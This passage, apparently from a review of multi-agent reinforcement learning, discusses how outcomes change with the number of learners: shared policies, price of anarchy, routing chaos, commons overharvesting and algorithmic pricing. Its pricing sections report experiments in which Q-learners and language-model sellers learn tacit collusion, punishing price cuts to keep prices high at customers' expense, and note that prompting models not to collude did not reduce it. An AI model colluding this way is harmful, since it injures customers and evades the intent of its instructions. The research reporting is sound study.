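Outside driving, a policy trained with a small group can sometimes control a much larger one. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) describes an energy system with up to 1,000 buildings but only two policies, one for each type of building. Training both with PPO took about 27 minutes, regardless of the number of buildings. The time needed to run the system grew roughly in proportion to that number. The buildings still coordinate through a consensus procedure that sets a common price for a shared constraint.

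*Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) trained a policy with at most 140 moving agents and used it to control 16,000 on a larger map, where the agents reached more destinations than with the methods it was compared against. The researchers also ran it with 20,000 agents. A shared calculation helps to allocate space on the map, so the agents do not rely on local information alone. They still choose their moves separately, and in dense crowds they often pick conflicting moves, which the simulator cancels. Letting the affected agents choose again increased the number of destinations reached.

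All of these systems have far fewer learning networks than players. This is a practical way to control many similar machines, because the amount of training need not grow with every machine added. But it does not test whether thousands of separate learners would converge. Suau and colleagues come closer to that case with 100 traffic lights, each of which trained its own policy in its own small simulator.

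### Language-model agents

Language models can also act as players. In the 2026 paper *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, a player's observation is a text prompt and its action is a whole response, including any messages to other players. Each player sees only its own prompt, so its information is local, but the number of possible responses is enormous.

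As in driving, researchers often train one model and use it for every player. *DecArena* (2026) places language-model agents in a communication network where each sees only local information. It compares three training methods, including group relative policy optimisation, which is related to PPO and learns directly from rewards. All three train one shared policy on small communication networks so that new agents can use it in much larger ones.

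The agents in *s³* (2026) also share a policy and a reward, but each keeps its own history. They have to work in team sizes that did not occur in training. The method compares the result of a whole team's attempt with those of other attempts, rather than estimating what each agent contributed.

Separate policies can be better when the players have different jobs. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trains one agent to search for information and another to write the answer, and compares one shared set of trainable weights with a separate set for each role. The shared weights did slightly better at first, perhaps because each role could learn from the other. The separate weights then overtook them, and their lead grew as the roles became more specialised. This comparison involved only two agents, and the training method passes learning signals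 between them, so neither version is strictly independent.

*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which different language models update their own policies but share answers that a checker has found to be correct. Each model answers questions alone, both in training and afterwards, so one model's learning does not change the problem another faces. This avoids the non-stationarity that makes independent learning difficult. The paper also cites an experiment in which eight copies of a small model exchanged their attempts without a central coordinator.

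## How the outcome for the group changes with the number of players

Players can converge to an equilibrium that is bad for all of them, as pairs in the climbing game do when they settle on b. When players share a limited resource, adding players often makes this problem worse. In a market, adding sellers usually lowers prices, which hurts the sellers but helps their customers.

### The price of anarchy

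The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses because its players choose separately. For a quantity that players want to minimise, such as travel time, it is the total in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total any joint policy can achieve. A value of 1 means the group loses nothing.

Suppose again that the river road always takes 30 minutes, while the bridge takes 20 minutes plus 0.02 minutes for each driver on it. With 1,000 drivers, 500 cross in equilibrium and everyone drives for 30 minutes. If only 250 crossed, they would take 25 minutes and the others would still take 30, so the average would be 28.75. Every driver could have this average if they took turns on the bridge. But Ruth could then save nearly five minutes on each of her river days by taking the bridge instead. She would delay each other driver on the bridge by about a second, and she has no reason to consider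 this delay.

The price of anarchy is 30/28.75, or about 1.04. It depends on the number of drivers:

| Drivers | Average minutes in equilibrium | Lowest possible average | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| 500 | 30 | 27.5 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 28.75 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 29.9 | 1.004 |

With 250 drivers, the group does best if everyone crosses, and everyone does. With 500 or more, the group wastes a total of 1,250 minutes a day regardless of its size, so the loss per driver shrinks as more drivers join.

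### A guarantee for Markov games

Leonardos and colleagues left open the question of the price of anarchy in Markov potential games. Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, prove a bound on it for games with a property called smoothness. They use values instead of costs and divide the players' total value by the highest possible total, so 1 is still ideal but lower numbers are worse.

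Let V(π) be the players' total value under the joint policy π. A game is (α, β)-smooth if, for any two joint policies π and π* and every starting state,

Σ Vᵢ(π*ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ α V(π*) − β V(π).

Each term on the left is the value player i would get by switching to its part of π* while everyone else kept to π. If π is a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching this way, so V(π) is at least the left-hand side. If π* is also the best joint policy, rearranging shows that the equilibrium achieves at least α/(1 + β) of the best total.

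For example, suppose N taxi drivers each choose one of N ranks, and one passenger is waiting at each rank. Drivers at the same rank have equal chances of getting the passenger. The best plan sends every driver to a different rank. If the drivers currently cover k ranks, this plan sends N − k of them to empty ranks, and each of these drivers would be certain to get a passenger if no one else moved. The left-hand side is therefore at least N − k, which is the best total minus the current one. So α and β are both 1, and drivers serve at least half the passengers in every equilibrium.

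Choosing a rank at random is an equilibrium of this game. It serves 75 percent of passengers with two drivers, 65 percent with ten and 63 percent with 1,000, so adding drivers lowers the share somewhat but can never push it below half. Other games have no such lower limit. In the coordination game with actions A and B, the worst equilibrium gets exponentially worse as the number of players grows.

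The floor applies regardless of how the players reached the equilibrium, so it covers independent policy gradients that converge to one in a smooth Markov potential game. If each player gets at least 90 percent of what it could get by deviating, the floor for α = β = 1 falls only from 50 to 47 percent.

Chen and colleagues also bound the number of learning rounds that can fall well below the floor. If the players find exact best replies, this bound grows roughly in proportion to N. However, the procedure they analyse lets only the player with the largest gain keep its new policy in each round. The players would have to compare their gains, so they would not be learning independently. Chen and colleagues leave open the question of simultaneous updates, but in their experiments with two, three and five players, natural gradient with simultaneous updates achieved the highest totals.

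### Traffic that never settles

Even a price of anarchy of 1 does not guarantee a good outcome for players who never reach an equilibrium. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) studies drivers who use multiplicative weights to choose between two roads whose travel times rise linearly with traffic.

Suppose there are two identical roads, and a trip on either takes 0.02 minutes for each driver using that road. Every driver takes the first road with probability 0.6. With 1,000 drivers, trips take 12 minutes on the first road and 8 on the second. A step size of 0.1 per minute moves the probability to 0.501, almost exactly the even split, which is best. With 10,000 drivers, trips take 120 and 80 minutes. The difference is ten times as large, so the same step size lowers the probability to 0.027. Nearly everyone then takes the second road, and the next day nearly everyone returns to the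 first. The drivers keep switching roads, and their trips take almost 200 minutes, compared with 100 under an even split.

When the best split is uneven, the paper proves that enough traffic makes the drivers' behaviour chaotic. Smaller steps prevent these swings for a given number of drivers, which is one reason the step sizes in Markov potential games shrink as N grows. Steps that shrink over time may not prevent them if the population keeps growing.

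### Overusing a shared resource

Leibo and colleagues (2017) trained independent deep Q-learners to gather apples that grew back however many the players took. The learners attacked each other when apples were scarce. Perolat and colleagues (2017) used a supply that could run out and found that independent learners could overuse it. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) varied the number of players, using independent PPO with a separate network for each player.

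Willis and colleagues used the game Commons Harvest, in which players pick apples from six patches and earn a reward of 1 per apple. Apples grow back faster when more are left in the patch, but never grow back once a patch is empty. The researchers started training with one player and added the others one at a time, training for 9,000 episodes at each stage. They repeated the whole process five times.

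A player on its own gathered the most apples. With two to four players, the total stayed high in all five runs. With five to seven players, it collapsed because they quickly ate all the apples and none could grow back.

The incentive to overharvest rises with the number of players. Suppose taking an apple reduces later harvests by three apples in total, and all players share this loss equally. A lone player would lose three apples by taking one, so it waits. With seven players, the one who takes the apple gains all of it and loses only 3/7 of an apple later, so they all take too many and end up with less.

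The collapse depends on the number of players relative to the resource, since the patches stayed the same size as players joined. In a second game, Clean Up, players must clean a river so that apples can grow. Willis and colleagues scaled apple growth and pollution with the number of players, and total reward rose steadily. It also rose in a third game, where eating mushrooms causes more to grow.

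The mushroom game also shows that a group can do badly for reasons other than a conflict of interests. Players trained together from the start mostly ate the mushrooms that rewarded only themselves. Each would have earned more by eating mushrooms with a shared reward, because these spread and the other players then ate them too. Players trained with PPO learned of this delayed benefit only when training began with a single player.

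### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which Q-learners set prices. In each period, every seller chooses one of 15 prices and observes its own profit. It also sees all the prices from the previous period, which the strict definition of independent learning does not allow. Otherwise the sellers learn separately and cannot communicate.

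Calvano and colleagues measure "profit gain" on a scale where 0 percent is the competitive profit, earned at the Nash equilibrium of a single period, and 100 percent is the profit of a monopolist that owned all the sellers. Two sellers reached 85 percent on average.

The sellers kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to lower its price for one period, the other cut its price too, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. In about half the runs of the main experiment, each seller's final policy was a best reply to the other's, so the sellers had reached an equilibrium that benefited them at their customers' expense. Sellers that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish cuts, ended up charging close to the competitive price.

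The profit gain fell as sellers joined:

| Sellers | Entries in each seller's Q-table | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,375 | 85% |
| 3 | 50,625 | 64% |
| 4 | 759,375 | 56% |

The competitive price also falls with more sellers, from about 1.47 with two to 1.33 with four, when the product costs 1 to make. If all sellers charged the same constant price, the profit gains in the table would correspond to prices of about 1.77 with two sellers and 1.63 with four.

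Poorer learning may explain some of the decline. Each additional seller makes the Q-table 15 times larger, because the state includes every seller's last price, but Calvano and colleagues kept the exploration schedule the same. When they let three sellers explore more, the profit gain rose from 64 to about 75 percent. When one seller entered and left the market at random during learning, the gain fell below 60 percent, and the others often failed to punish price cuts effectively.

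In *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), Hettich tested larger markets with deep Q-learning. Profits fell quickly as the number of firms increased, but were still slightly above the competitive level with ten firms.

### Would this happen in real markets?

With moderate exploration, Calvano and colleagues' sellers typically needed about 850,000 periods to converge, or about 97 years if prices change once an hour. Martucci and colleagues cite a 2026 critique by den Boer and colleagues, who consider such convergence times implausible.

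Calvano and colleagues point out that prices rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their algorithms in simulation first. They tested this by pairing trained sellers with new rivals. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Better algorithms can also learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used soft actor-critic, a neural-network method that can choose any price within a range and applies what it learns about one price to similar ones. Two sellers could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices change hourly. In 36 percent of simulations, they had also learned punishments that made one-period price cuts unprofitable. In the rest, a seller could typically have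 gained only hundredths of a percent by cutting its price. Frick tested only two sellers, so we don't know whether larger groups would learn as quickly.

Another objection is that high prices may only reflect incomplete learning. In the model of *Learning to Charge More* (2025), prices become fixed when sellers stop experimenting, and sellers never learn how much they could gain by undercutting rivals. A firm with a better algorithm could then profit by lowering its price. The punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed are evidence against this explanation in their market, but it may apply in other markets.

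The results also depend on the algorithm. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews experiments in which collusion disappeared when Q-learners explored enough or moved from their training environment to a different market. It also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. However, *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found prices above the competitive level with PPO and deep Q-learning as well.

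Customers can benefit when sellers also compete for advertising. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), Q-learners set their prices and their advertising bids. Under some market conditions, their prices ended up below the competitive level. Sellers that coordinate on low bids spend less on advertising and can pass some of the savings on to customers.

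Frick cites some evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations. Margins rose by almost a third after nearby competitors had adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station had. The increase took a couple of years.

### Prices set by language models

Sellers that run on language models can raise prices much sooner. The models' weights do not change during these experiments. The sellers adapt because each prompt includes recent prices and profits, and often the model's own notes.

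In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), sellers using a version of DeepSeek-R1 began to sustain high prices after an average of 195 rounds with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four. With five sellers, this did not happen within 1,000 rounds in any of the ten runs.

Four sellers can be much faster with other models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) ran four-seller markets for 200 rounds, using a small, cheap model from each of four companies. When all the sellers used the same model, the average profit gain was 79 percent for Claude, 72 percent for Gemini and 24 percent for DeepSeek. GPT sellers made no gain because they raised prices above the monopoly level and lost customers.

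Markets that mixed different models were not significantly less collusive overall than single-model markets, but those with one seller of each model were less collusive than the single-model average. The outcome therefore depends on the models' tendencies as well as the number of sellers. Two GPT sellers among the four were enough to keep prices from settling.

The prompt can also affect the outcome. In two-seller markets, *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) measured prices and profits with an index that is positive when prices exceed the competitive level. A prompt that emphasised competition lowered GPT-5's median index from 0.54 to 0.36. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median stayed above 1 with either prompt.

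### Changing the rewards or the rules

A designer can improve the outcome for the group while each player still learns only from its own reward. In the two-road example, a toll on the bridge is enough. When 250 drivers are on the bridge, one more delays each of them by 0.02 minutes, or five minutes in total. If drivers value the toll at five minutes, they cross only until the trip takes 25 minutes, which happens at 250 drivers. This number is best for the group whenever there are at least 250 drivers.

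The toll alone makes nobody better off. Drivers on the bridge save five minutes but pay for them, and the others still take 30 minutes. The benefit comes from spending the revenue, which is worth 1,250 minutes a day. If 1,000 drivers share it equally, each gains the equivalent of 1.25 minutes.

The toll can also adjust to traffic. Suppose each driver pays for the delay they cause the others, which is 0.02 minutes times the number of other drivers on the bridge. When one driver changes roads, the change in their travel time plus toll equals the change in everyone's total travel time. The game therefore has a potential equal to minus the total travel time, so independent learners that raise the potential also improve the outcome for the group. A common reward would align their interests in the same way, but each driver's feedback would then contain the noise from everyone's trips. However,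 whoever sets the toll has to know how traffic affects travel times.

Willis and colleagues instead had players exchange rewards. Each player keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. In the example where taking an apple loses the group three later apples, a player in a group of seven would gain s by taking it and lose 0.43, so it would hold back if s were below 0.43. With 14 players, s would have to be below 0.21.

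The seven players who had learned to overharvest continued training while s was gradually lowered. Together they gathered about 208 apples per episode at s = 0.46, 295 at 0.33, and 540 at 0.29. Lowering s further did not help. When players learned without this gradual lowering, s = 0.29 also worked better than a fully common reward, perhaps because each player could still see the effects of its own actions more clearly. But even 540 apples was fewer than one player gathered alone, so the seven still interfered with each other.

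In Clean Up, total reward was highest at s = 0.25. Before the exchange, three players in one recorded run cleaned the river only until apples appeared. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full time and got its reward from its share of the others' apples.

Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2026), in *EU-ETS under attack?*, simulated what would happen if Italy removed the carbon price, a charge on emissions, from the bids of certain gas power plants. Electricity companies used independent PPO to learn when to invest, and a simulated policymaker ran auctions for renewable energy and storage. From 2025 to 2040, removing the carbon price lowered total system cost by 9 to 12 percent but raised emissions by 8 to 57 percent. Emissions rose least when the state supported green investment most strongly. The savings shrank to between 2 and 8 percent in the final years. The experiment did not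 test whether these effects depend on the number of companies.

Designers can also change the rules instead of the rewards. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a learned planner that divides a shared resource among neighbours but does not control how they use it. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which language models set prices in pairs of sellers. Prompting the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.
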